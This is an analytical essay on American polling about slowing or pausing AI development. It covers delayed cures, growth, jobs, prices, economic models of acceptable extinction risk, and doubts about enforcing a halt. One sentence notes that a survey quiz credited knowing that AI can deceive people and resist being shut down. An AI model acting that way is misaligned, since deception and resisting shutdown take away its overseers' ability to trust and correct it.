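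People dispute whether the cures depend on those systems, but some of the strongest advocates of a halt accept that many might. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, grants that such AI could bring treatments for cancer, heart disease and ageing "far faster". It argues, however, that superintelligence built in a rush would kill the same patients along with everyone else. It also calls "now or never" a false choice, since people could still have the benefits after taking the time to build the technology safely. Under this approach, patients would have to wait, and the argument will persuade only those who think the danger is real.

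Others share Pierson's doubt that more powerful AI would bring cures as soon as its developers hope. One person discussing *The costs of caution* pointed out that scientists designed the covid vaccine very quickly, and that most of the time went to human trials, manufacturing and distribution. Extra AI researchers would not remove those steps, though this person still expected a massive boost to medicine. Another participant replied that medical research could still jump forward by a century despite such bottlenecks. If trials are the main obstacle, a two-year pause might delay a typical drug by much less than two years.

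Medical AI and general AI are also harder to separate in practice than in a survey question. Researchers use general models for biology too, so Anthropic's restrictions on Fable 5 could hamper cancer research even without a pause. The effect on medicine depends on the type of policy. A ban on training superhuman systems could exempt a tumour detector, but the bill to stop data centre construction could slow both medical and general AI, since both need computing power. People who support "slowing AI" may not know which of these policies they are agreeing to.

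Some supporters of a pause accept that it would delay cures, while others expect medical AI to continue. A pollster could separate the two groups by describing the pause differently to random halves of a sample. One half would read that medical AI is exempt, and the other that the pause delays treatments for Alzheimer's disease by three years. People who accept the wait would support either version, but those who expect medical AI to continue would be less likely to support the version with the delay.

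## Slower growth, lost jobs and higher prices

A slowdown might delay AI's economic effects as well as its medical benefits. AI could speed up economic growth, change the number of jobs and make goods cheaper, and people may react differently to each. Hardly anyone wants slower growth. But most Americans expect AI to destroy jobs, so a question that mentions jobs may increase their support for a slowdown. Lower prices would help almost every household, but pollsters have barely asked about them.

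### Growth

The closest published question on growth is nearly three years old. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* covers a survey, conducted 18–24 January 2024, that gave US adults an argument for each side. The argument for speeding up was that AI will bring technology that "makes our lives better and our economies richer". The argument for slowing down was that AI poses safety risks and could disrupt workers' livelihoods. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 (speed up) to 7 (slow down).

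Some 47% leaned towards slowing down, 24% leaned towards speeding up and 29% chose the midpoint. About half of those who leaned towards slowing down (24% of the whole sample) chose the far end of the scale. Verasight gives the sample as 3,000 in its summary but 1,000 in its technical details, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. The smaller number probably applies to this question, because a sample of 3,000 would normally have a margin of about two points. Verasight also sometimes gives different questions to separate groups of 1,000, as it did for its *2026 Predictions* (2026).

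Slowing down led by 23 points, but a far larger share wanted to speed up than the 2–8% who said AI was moving too slowly in 2026 polls by The Economist and YouGov, Blue Rose Research and AP-NORC. The economic argument for speed may explain part of the difference. Opinion may also have changed in two years, and people could lean towards speed on the scale without calling the current pace too slow.

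The question is a poor test of how growth alone affects support, because the argument for slowing down was partly economic too. It also included no claim that slower AI would leave the country poorer.

An older survey by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) gives some idea of what people want when they expect growth. The institute polled 1,053 people on 3 May in 2023 or 2024, judging by the policies it asked about. When respondents had to choose AI's biggest effect, 30% chose more economic growth and 70% chose the destruction of good jobs. When they had to choose a direction for AI progress, 17% wanted it to go faster and 83% slower. Even if everyone who wanted faster progress also chose growth, at least 13% of all respondents, or 43% of those who chose growth, must have wanted slower progress.

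This suggests that many people would accept some lost growth, but the 83% is probably inflated because respondents could not say that the pace was about right. Some of those who expected growth and chose "slower" may have wanted only a small change, or none. In the same survey, 50% agreed that it would be good to stop AI progress or slow it significantly, and 33% disagreed.

The most recent survey, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans). Most adults also rated economic growth as highly important, as did about 8 in 10 for protecting workers but only about half for promoting innovation.

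At least 14% of adults must both want more attention to growth and think AI is moving too fast, and the true share is probably much larger. But respondents rated each goal separately and never had to choose between them. The ranking of the goals is more useful than this overlap, because people put workers well above innovation. An argument about growth may therefore have little effect if they think the growth will come from replacing workers.

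Republicans cared more about economic growth than Democrats did and were less worried about the pace of AI development. This pattern fits the view that support for a slowdown is easily weakened, but it can't show that growth changed anyone's mind, because Republicans may have been following Trump.

When Fox News asked voters to choose between priorities for AI regulation, 80% chose protecting public interests and 19% chose promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Republicans were almost as likely to choose protecting the public, at 77%. But "public interests" could include a healthy economy, so voters who cared about growth didn't have to pick innovation.

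Opponents of a slowdown also have to persuade people that AI helps the economy. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, conducted on 17–20 April 2026 with a margin of error of three points. In that poll, 42% thought AI mostly hurt the national economy, 27% thought it helped and 30% thought it made no difference. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 38% of the public expected AI to have a negative effect on the economy over the next ten years and 19% expected a positive one. So if a pollster says that a slowdown would reduce growth, most voters will hear a claim they don't already believe. Some would accept it for the sake of the question, and others would disregard it.

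### Jobs

Fortune quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main concern about AI is job losses, including his own. He imagines self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. For a driver with that fear, slower AI could mean several more years of pay. In the simple model from earlier, C, the cost of a pause that the person has in mind, would then be negative, because the driver would see an economic benefit in slowing AI even without considering safety.

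Most Americans expect AI to reduce employment, as this argument assumes. In the April Fox News poll, 56% said AI mostly hurt job creation and 21% said it helped. Verasight's *March 2026 Variety Survey* (2026) found that 78% believed AI would increase unemployment. A poll that described job losses as a result of slowing AI would contradict what these people expect, while one that described them as a result of fast AI development would give these people a second reason to support a slowdown.

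There is some evidence that people who fear for jobs also want slower AI, even though the government could retrain workers or support their incomes instead. In a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez found that many people thought AI would harm consumers and replace workers. Those beliefs predicted support for policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. In *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2024) describe a slightly smaller group who think AI can improve workers' skills and who prefer retraining and education to holding AI back.

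This is a correlation, and a general dislike of new technology could produce both the fear and the policy preference. Age differences don't show whether one causes the other. In the May Economist/YouGov poll, young adults were less likely than older ones to say "too fast", yet YouGov reports that they were more likely to worry about AI replacing jobs they depend on. If job fears were the main reason for wanting slower AI, young adults should have been more likely to say "too fast". In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were indeed more concerned than those aged 60 or older. Young adults were also more likely to tell YouGov that AI would bring economic gains for everyone, which may have offset some of their worry about jobs.

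A poll question that made people choose between workers and innovation is also easy to misread. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* asked which goal should matter more to the government in managing AI's growth. Some 58% chose helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, through new jobs and basic benefits, even if this limited what American technology companies could earn. Incentives for those companies to keep innovating and outcompete the world, even if they profited while eliminating American jobs, drew 20%. The other 22% were unsure. Half of Trump voters chose the workers, and 24% chose the companies.

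Neither option involved slowing AI down. Someone who wanted to build AI as fast as possible and tax the proceeds would have picked the option that favoured workers. That option sacrificed only company profit, which most respondents would not miss. The other option combined a national benefit with lost jobs and corporate gain, so the result can't separate concern for workers from resentment of technology companies. The result does show that people will turn down a promise of innovation when they think other people will lose their jobs for it.

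Blue Rose Research also found that 52% of respondents were concerned that they or someone in their family would lose a job in the next year, and that 56% were concerned when the question added "because of artificial intelligence". The second figure should not be higher, since anyone who loses a job to AI has lost a job. Perhaps the added words gave people something specific to worry about. Polls that mention AI and unemployment together may therefore create some of the fear they measure.

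### An experiment with economic arguments

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested whether arguments about growth and jobs change what people want from politicians. They preregistered their plan before collecting data, then ran the experiment between 10 October and 4 November 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They randomly assigned each person to read one of three short speeches by an invented politician, or no speech.

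The optimistic speech predicted higher productivity, new jobs and an expanding economy, and promised policies to promote automation and AI. The pessimistic speech predicted profits for "tech tycoons", fewer jobs and lower wages, and promised to protect workers. A balanced speech combined the two. Among respondents who read no speech, 64% said politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The table shows how much each speech changed that share, in percentage points, after adjusting for respondents' characteristics.

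| Speech | All three countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −5.7 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +2.8 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +6.3 |

Policy views shifted slightly. The balanced speech described benefits as well as losses and still increased demand for intervention overall, which suggests that the threat to jobs had more effect than the promise of productivity. In the United States alone, the speech's effect was small enough to be due to chance.

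The American drop after the optimistic speech is the closest this evidence comes to measuring the effect of economic promises. It is just over the five-point marker suggested earlier for durable support, with a margin of error of about four points. But Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference between countries, so the smaller average for all three may be a better guide. Even that average is uncertain, because without the adjustment for respondents' characteristics, a difference that large would appear by chance almost one time in ten if the speech had no effect.

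The average drop came entirely from people who were already pessimistic about AI and jobs. Their response to good economic news suggests that job fears may not keep support for restraint firm. The effects on policy views were about twice as large among people who made fewer than three mistakes on questions about the speech they had read, so an attentive audience might change its views more.

The experiment has two larger limits as a test of support for a slowdown. Politicians can intervene to promote AI as well as to restrain it, so a "yes" meant different things to different people. Also, none of the nine policies offered to respondents would have slowed AI directly. The closest was a tax on firms that use robots. The pessimistic speech made this tax more popular than the optimistic speech did, by 4.5 points in the United States.

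The effects had also faded about two months later, when a smaller follow-up of 2,991 people found no remaining difference between the groups in whether they wanted politicians to intervene. A single speech is weaker than a national advertising campaign, but the result shows that a shift within one survey may not last. The pessimistic speech's effect faded too, so campaigners who rely on job fears would also have to keep repeating their message.

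### Prices

No published poll question about slowing AI seems to list cheaper goods, services or medicine as a benefit of faster AI, so nobody appears to have tested how the prospect of lower prices affects support for a slowdown. Pollsters who connect AI with prices tend to ask about the bills it raises. In RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, for example, only 12% would support a data centre that added $50 to monthly energy costs.

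Research on automation suggests that the omission matters. Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024) surveyed 8,033 people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States in March 2022 for *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*. The survey asked about a firm that introduced new technology. Two-thirds of respondents took part in a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies the features of each case to estimate how much each one matters. Each participant saw four tables with different changes in jobs, wages and the price of the firm's product, and judged whether the firm's decision was fair.

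Price had the largest effect. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average fairness rating was 3.19 when the price stayed the same and 3.52 when it halved, for example from $25,000 to $12,500 for a car. People also cared about job losses and wage cuts, but less. Whether the firm produced cars, planes, smartphones or vaccines made no difference, which suggests that cheaper medicine might not be more persuasive than other cheaper goods.

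The other participants read a short text instead of the tables. Those who read only about lost jobs and wages gave an average fairness rating of 3.23. Those who read that the technology would create some jobs, destroy others and perhaps lower prices gave an average of 3.68, compared with 3.37 for the group that saw exact figures. Vague benefits were more persuasive than specific ones, perhaps because people imagined larger gains than the tables showed. A poll that mentioned "lower prices" might persuade more people than one that specified a 20% cut.

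Support for retraining, a basic income, an automation tax and the other government policies was about the same in all three groups. But Magistro and colleagues asked about policy only once, after the last table, so they could not test whether a large price cut on its own would have changed policy views. People might also find a firm's decision fair and still want the government to slow the technology down.

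*Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* describes a later conjoint experiment on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues found that about 6,000 Americans and Canadians were at least as sensitive to changes in prices as to changes in employment. If cheaper goods matter as much to people as jobs do, opponents of a slowdown might persuade more people by talking about household bills than about growth.

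They would have a receptive audience in one respect, since 61% of Americans told Blue Rose Research in December 2025 that life had become less affordable over the past year, and 9% said more affordable. But people hearing a campaign would have to trust companies to pass on their savings, whereas people in the experiments knew what would happen to prices. In the same survey, 56% said that big corporations were raising prices unfairly and that the government should impose stronger controls.

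### Who people expect to gain

All three costs depend on who people think will benefit. A fall in growth is a loss to someone who expects a share of it. To someone who expects companies to keep the money, it may be no loss at all. The cost term in the simple model can include this:

C = q × s × G − J

G is the economic gain that a slowdown would give up, q is the chance that the gain is real, s is the share of it that the person expects people like them to receive, and J is the value of the jobs and wages they think a slowdown would protect. Suppose a campaign warns that a slowdown would give up gains from fast AI worth $3,000 a year to the average household. Someone who thinks there is a one in two chance that the gain is real, and expects a fifth of it to reach people like them, would count the loss as $300 a year. If they also think a slowdown would protect wages worth $500 a year, C is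 minus $200, and the warning gives them no reason to oppose a slowdown.

These numbers are invented, but polls suggest that q and s are low for many Americans. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research found that 36% trusted leaders in government and the technology industry when they said that AI would create productivity that benefits everyone, while 56% did not. Only 26% trusted the same leaders when they said that AI would not cause widespread job losses. Because the poll attributed both statements to leaders, some people may have distrusted the leaders more than they doubted the economic claims. Gallup found that only 27% of Americans in 2026 trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

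People who expect everyone to benefit economically from AI are more positive about it. According to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 55% of those who expected this were optimistic about AI's long-term effects, while 69% of those who doubted it were pessimistic. The April Fox News poll found that 54% of voters in households earning $100,000 or more had a favourable view of AI, against 43% of all voters. Richer people are more likely to own shares in AI companies, though they may also use AI more.

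People may care about other people's share of the benefits as well as their own. In the European and American experiment, the speeches changed how often people mentioned job losses as a reason for policy, but not how likely they thought they were to lose their own jobs. Many respondents seem to have been thinking about workers in general. Promising someone extra household income might therefore fail to persuade them if they expect their neighbours to be laid off.

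Distrust of companies doesn't always lead to support for a slowdown. In the Blue Rose Research poll, 55% said that technology companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should be financially responsible for the American jobs it eliminates. When asked how to pay for a programme to protect workers, 49% preferred a tax on the companies that profit most from AI and 27% preferred a tax on people with more than $50 million. If voters believed in such a programme, both s and V, the value of the best alternative to a pause, would rise, and some supporters of slower AI might decide they no longer needed it. Without such a programme, people who are warned about lost growth would have to give up protection for the sake of money that many of them expect to go to someone else.

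## Whether people want the promised gains, and how much risk they would justify

A warning about lost benefits can change people's answers only if they believe AI would bring those benefits and want them. Most Americans expect AI to help medical research, but few expect it to help the economy. Some of the futures that technologists look forward to are also less popular than technologists assume. Even people who expect and want a benefit may think it isn't worth the risk.

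### Which benefits people believe in

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys of about 1,300 US adults each. In February and March, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research over the next ten years and 16% expected a negative one. For the economy, 19% expected a positive effect. Democrats and Republicans were equally hopeful about medical research (57% each), but 13% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans were hopeful about the economy. A warning that slowing AI would mean lost cures would therefore sound plausible to most people in both parties, unlike a warning about lost growth.

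The June and July survey asked about six other areas instead of repeating those two questions. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all six, including education (29% positive, 40% negative) and jobs (12% positive, 58% negative). Of the 13 areas in the two surveys, medical research was the only one where optimists outnumbered pessimists.

Expectations about AI's overall effect barely changed between the surveys. In the spring, 17% expected it to affect the country positively and 42% negatively, compared with 18% and 39% in the summer. Yet opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%. Nearly all the summer respondents had also taken part in the spring, so a different sample can't explain the rise. People seem to have become more opposed to this part of the AI industry without becoming more pessimistic about AI itself, although data centres also raise local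 worries about water and electricity.

Belief in medical benefits doesn't seem to reduce the demand for regulation much. Among people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 72% expected it to help medical research, compared with 31% of those who had not used it at all. But 60% of the frequent users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 67% of non-users. The survey included 195 non-users, so that difference could be due to chance. These results are consistent with support for a slowdown lasting even when people expect medical benefits, although someone can want more regulation without wanting AI slowed.

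Another pair of polls suggests that optimism about medical AI fell sharply within a year, although the two polls worded the subject differently. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found in April 2025 that 59% of adults thought AI would do more good than harm for "medical advances", while 24% thought it would do more harm than good. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about "health care" in March 2026, and the figures were 43% and 45%. The balance of opinion fell 37 points, from plus 35 to minus 2.

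Most of that fall probably came from the change in wording from "medical advances" to "health care". Quinnipiac asked about daily life and education in the same words both years, and the balance fell by 15 points on each. If opinion on medicine fell by the same amount, the new wording would account for the other 22 points. The Annenberg result supports this explanation, because 57% were still hopeful about medical research in early 2026.

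"Health care" may also make people think of insurers and hospitals. In 2025, 71% told Quinnipiac University they would not be comfortable with AI screening health insurance claims. A year later, 81% wanted a human and an AI to read medical scans together even if the AI were proven more accurate, and only 3% would rely on the AI alone. Opponents of a slowdown would therefore do better to talk about new cures than about better health care.

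### Whether people want what AI might bring

Pollsters have paid less attention to whether people want the more ambitious benefits. Curing diseases was the most popular hope in Anthropic's large survey, but the evidence on wealth and leisure is mostly informal. Starting in early 2025, a participant in online AI debates paid a polling firm to ask Americans unusual questions, each answered by 200 to 500 people. One question described a world where everyone could work on whatever they liked, for as long as they liked, and still live well while robots did the rest. Only 51% thought this would make the world better, and 25% thought it would make the world worse.

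The author suspected that the robots had put people off, so in another version goods appeared by magic, without being taken from anyone. Support fell to 38%, with 34% opposed. When asked in a third version whether it would be good if everyone earned ten times as much after inflation, 39% said yes and 19% said no.

Some people may have rejected the offer because it sounded too good to be true. Others may value work for its own sake or have expected prices to rise despite the mention of inflation. In any case, promising that AI will make everyone rich may not persuade many people to oppose a slowdown.

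When asked whether they would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth, with the freedom to change their minds, 66% of people said yes and 14% said no. But people were evenly split, at 35% each, on whether technology to extend healthy life should be a top priority for humanity. A poll about delayed treatments might therefore get different answers depending on whether it mentioned the respondent's own health or medical progress in general.

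Only 6% thought building superintelligence was a good idea, and 75% thought it was a bad one. If these samples represent the country, at least 41% of adults would like to live forever and also oppose building the technology that some developers say could make it possible. Many of them may see no conflict, since only 35% thought superhuman AI would ever be possible.

These surveys are too small to give precise figures. The samples ranged from 200 to 500 people, which gives margins of error from about seven points down to about four, and weighting widens them. The firm, which the author did not name, also recruited people who answer online polls for gift cards. But sampling error is far too small to explain the 75% opposed to superintelligence or the 13-point gap between the robot and magic versions.

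### Good reasons to build AI, and a pause

Bryson Gillette's survey for the Future of Life Institute, conducted online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, asked people to rate benefits of advanced AI as reasons to develop it and risks as reasons not to. Respondents first read a description of "expert-level AI", meaning systems that work on their own and match skilled professionals at tasks such as running research projects or treating patients. They also read that supporters expected many benefits and critics warned of significant risks. They then rated seven benefits and six risks. They did the same for "superhuman AI", with six of each.

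| Benefit | Type of AI | Good reason to develop it | Bad reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curing diseases | Expert-level | 83% | 8% |
| Faster economic growth | Expert-level | 70% | 11% |
| Abundance and an end to scarcity | Superhuman | 66% | 13% |
| Ending disease, ageing and death | Superhuman | 58% | 22% |

Respondents could agree that economic growth was a good reason to develop AI without expecting AI to produce it. That probably explains why 70% agreed when so few people in the Annenberg survey expected AI to help the economy.

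Most respondents also considered the risks good reasons not to develop AI. Possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, according to 66%. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. At least 47% must therefore have both supported the pause and considered cures a good reason to develop expert-level AI.

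These answers are consistent, because people can see a good reason to develop AI and a better reason to wait. The survey did not ask them to choose between a cure and a pause. A pause "until proven safe" also leaves the cure available later, so supporters may have felt they were postponing it rather than giving it up. On a separate question about superhuman AI, 30% said that nobody should ever develop it, and about 34% said that developers should wait until it was safe and controllable. The second group, just over half of the two combined, could still hope for the benefits.

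Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, may have raised the figures for both the benefits and the pause. Some 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, so at least 37% supported both this and an immediate pause. Development can't be slow and paused at the same time, so many respondents were probably approving of caution in general.

If the questionnaire followed the order of the published report, people read about cures and growth before giving their view on a pause. The 64% support would then be notable, since it is only three points below the support Verasight found without mentioning benefits. But respondents had also read about extinction and mass unemployment, which could have offset the effect of reading about the benefits.

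People who knew more about AI were more impressed by its benefits and also more cautious. Among those who did best in a quiz about what AI can already do, 91% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 68% of those who did worst. The top group was also more likely to want superhuman AI delayed until it was safe or never built (72%, compared with 49% of the bottom group). However, the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so people who already worried about such behaviour were likely to score well. This weakens the evidence that support for delay is durable.

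### How much risk growth would justify

These surveys did not ask how large a chance of disaster people would accept for a benefit. The Stanford economist Charles Jones calculated an answer for an idealised society in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in an economics journal in 2024). He compares never using advanced AI with using it and facing a single, immediate chance that everyone dies.

Let U₀ be people's lifetime welfare without AI, U₁ their welfare if AI succeeds, and δ the chance of extinction, with death counting as zero. Using AI is worthwhile if (1 − δ) × U₁ is greater than U₀, so the highest acceptable risk is

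δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁

If AI would double the number of healthy years in a life and change nothing else, U₁ is twice U₀ and the highest acceptable risk is 50%. If higher incomes would raise welfare by 25%, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 1/1.25, or 20%.

A 25% rise in welfare takes much more than a 25% rise in income, because each extra dollar matters less to a richer person. Economists use a number called γ (gamma) to describe how fast the value of an extra dollar falls. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so the total gain has a ceiling.

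To put welfare and survival on the same scale, Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If today's consumption is 1, a year of life at consumption c then has a welfare of

6 + log c when γ = 1, or 7 − 1/c when γ = 2

Welfare from a year of life today is 6 whether γ is 1 or 2. To raise it by a quarter, to 7.5, consumption would have to grow about 4.5-fold when γ is 1. When γ is 2, no increase in consumption would be enough, because welfare can never exceed 7, which is a sixth above today's level.

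The full calculation also counts the growth that people would have had without AI. Jones assumes that consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it. Future welfare is discounted by 2% a year, half for the ordinary chance of dying and half for impatience. With γ at 2, lifetime welfare is

U₀ = 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325

U₁ = 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 ≈ 341.7

The highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Growth five times as fast raises lifetime welfare by only about 5%, because people would have become richer anyway and further income soon adds little to welfare.

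### Why longer lives change the answer

The result is very different if AI also helps people live longer. Jones considers a case in which AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years. With γ at 2, U₁ rises to about 458 and the highest acceptable risk rises to 29%. The table gives his results for different values of γ, including an extreme case in which AI makes consumption infinite immediately.

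| Value of γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer life matters so much because extra years don't lose value the way extra dollars do. A person who avoids dying of cancer gains years of life, which are also what extinction would take away. In a later talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) gives similar results but puts the limit for growth alone at "2% or less" when γ is 2 or 3, so the figure for γ = 2 is less certain than the table suggests.

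People are more likely to believe in AI's medical benefits than its economic ones, and the medical benefits would justify a larger risk. This is another reason to expect a question about delayed cures to reduce support for a pause more than a question about lost growth would. But whether the medical benefits justify the risk depends on how dangerous people think AI is. In one survey that asked for a percentage, Americans put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 26% on average. That is close to the largest risk those benefits would justify if AI halves the death rate and γ is 2 or 3. The answers were heavily skewed, though, so a typical respondent probably gave a much lower figure.

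The results also depend on how much weight future generations get. If AI brings only wealth, giving them more weight pushes the acceptable risk of extinction towards zero, because extinction would prevent all of them from living. If AI also halves the death rate, giving them more weight can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. Most voters have probably never thought about the question this way.

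Jones points out that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction the same as the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases, but many people feel that the end of humanity would be much worse. Anyone who agrees should accept less risk than the table allows.

The model also predicts that poorer people will be more willing to accept risks from AI, because extra income is worth more to them. But in a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, richer Americans were more optimistic about AI: 52% of people in households earning more than $200,000 expected it to do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 26% in households earning less than $50,000. The model assumes that AI raises everyone's consumption at the same rate, while many poorer Americans may expect little of that gain.

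### When the benefits can wait

The largest omission for judging a pause is that the model offers no chance to use AI later, when it might be safer. Its limits apply to a choice between AI now and no AI ever. Someone who supports a temporary pause has to compare the risk now with the risk after waiting. If δ₁ is the risk now, δ₂ the risk after the pause, and d the share of AI's benefits to welfare and life that the delay would cost, waiting is better when

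(1 − δ₂) × (1 − d) > 1 − δ₁

Here d is a share of U₁, so it counts both deaths during the wait and delayed income. Suppose that AI would double healthy life but carry a 20% risk of extinction if used now. That risk is far below the 50% limit, so using AI now would be better than never using it. But if a five-year pause would halve the risk to 10%, waiting would be better than using it now, as long as d were below about 11%. A person can therefore want the cures badly, accept a considerable risk to get them, and still support the pause.

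In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a similar result from assumptions that favour speed. He counts only people alive today and supposes that superintelligence could raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If superintelligence must be built now or never, the same formula gives a maximum acceptable risk of 97% that everyone dies. Critics objected that such a gamble would probably kill everyone for the sake of a small chance of very long lives. Once Bostrom allows for waiting while safety improves, he finds that the best delay is often a few years when the initial risk is high. When the risk is low, it is usually best to go ahead at once, because people would keep dying of other causes during a delay.

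Even a short pause can be a mistake if it doesn't reduce the risk enough. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds a six-month pause to a version of Jones's model in which AI brings 30% annual growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction. The pause cuts that annual risk by a twentieth or a tenth. It raises welfare by up to 3.3% in the most favourable case, but lowers it slightly in most of the others. The pause helps only when extra income keeps much of its value as people get richer, probably because people would otherwise use the AI only briefly, leaving little risk for a pause to remove.

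*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives a sense of how much income people might reasonably give up for safety. Jones notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. He applies this to spending on safety, but the same arithmetic works for a slowdown. A slowdown that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth up to $100,000 per person in lost income, and a cut of a tenth of a point would be worth up to $10,000.

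## Doubts that a halt could be enforced

Giving up income for a slowdown is a waste if it doesn't make anyone safer. A halt could fail because companies or governments secretly broke it, because countries that never agreed to it kept developing AI, or because the government in charge couldn't enforce it. Pollsters have asked a lot about rivals such as China, a little about trust in government and almost nothing about secret violations. They don't seem to have run a split-sample experiment that raises one of these doubts and then asks about a pause, so the effect on support has to be inferred.

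### How a doubt adds to a cost

In the simple model from earlier, someone who weighs consequences, and whose only alternative is to carry on as now, backs a halt when

p × B > C

Suppose a person supports a halt only if pB > C, where p is the chance that the halt holds, B is the harm it would avert and C is the benefits lost. If B is 100 and C is 20, p must exceed 0.2. If a pollster then mentions delayed cures and the person raises C to 50, p must exceed 0.5.

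Suppose this person thinks p is 0.6. They support the halt whether or not they hear about cures, because 60 is more than both 20 and 50. If an opponent persuades them that p is only 0.3 but doesn't mention cures, they still support it, because 30 is more than 20. But if they hear both arguments, they oppose it, because 30 is less than 50. Neither argument alone would have changed this person's mind, so a campaign that used both could reduce support by more than the sum of their separate effects.

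Polls that test one argument at a time would miss any extra effect of hearing two together. To measure it, a pollster would need four random groups, which would hear about the benefits a slowdown could delay, the doubts that a halt could be enforced, both or neither. Measuring the extra effect to within five percentage points would take about 1,500 people per group, twice as many per group as a simple comparison of two wordings.

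Doubts about enforcement matter much less to people who expect to lose little from a pause. Someone who expects medical AI to continue during a pause might put C at 5, and would support the pause even if it had only a one in ten chance of holding.

Mild doubts can also add up. Suppose a halt holds only if rivals join, inspectors catch cheats and the government does its job. If each has an independent 80% chance, p is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, which is barely enough when C is 50. At 70% each, p falls to 0.34, which is too low.

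### Secret violations

No published American poll seems to include a question on whether inspectors could detect a secret effort to train a powerful AI system. Proposals for monitoring a halt often rely on tracking the specialised chips that training requires, and many Americans like that idea. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey by the research firm Public First in which 53% wanted data centres and advanced chips to be tracked now, and 59% wanted an intergovernmental organisation to monitor AI safety. People can want monitoring without believing that it would catch everyone.

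In February 2024, the Program for Public Consultation asked 3,610 registered voters about a treaty on large-scale AI. Member countries would disclose their large AI programs, accept inspections, and press other countries to do the same. Respondents had already read that AI might create life-saving drugs and add several trillion dollars to the world economy. After hearing arguments on both sides, 77% wanted the United States to work towards the treaty, including 71% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats.

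That is a lot of support for an agency with what the researchers call "intrusive powers". But the question presented inspections as a solution and compared the treaty to those on nuclear and biochemical weapons. It didn't ask respondents to consider that inspections might fail. The treaty would also have regulated AI projects, not stopped them, so voters didn't have to give up new drugs or economic growth to support it.

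Americans are much less confident that China would keep its word. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, found that 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with possible agreements to limit AI development. The figure was 82% among Republicans and 66% among Democrats.

This distrust need not turn people against a treaty, since countries want inspections mainly when they don't trust each other. If the 74% and the 77% described the same public, at least 51% would distrust China and still want the treaty. The figures come from different surveys, so this overlap is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that saying "China would cheat" may persuade fewer people than opponents of a halt expect, at least when the proposal includes inspections.

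### Rivals that carry on

Losing a lead and being unable to enforce a halt are different problems. The United States could fully enforce a halt at home and still lose its lead to a country that never agreed to stop. It could also keep its lead while the halt failed because American companies secretly broke the rules. In the model, losing the lead raises C, and failing to enforce the halt lowers p.

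Whether other countries also halt matters more for some fears than for others. An American law could protect a truck driver's job for a few years even if China filled its own roads with self-driving trucks. It would do much less for someone who fears extinction, because an uncontrollable system would threaten everyone wherever it was built.

Most poll questions about rivals don't separate the two problems. Public First asked whether the United States should develop AI rapidly to stay at the technological frontier, or responsibly, even if it had to slow down and countries such as China took the lead. Forty-three percent chose the frontier, 35% chose responsible development, and 22% didn't know.

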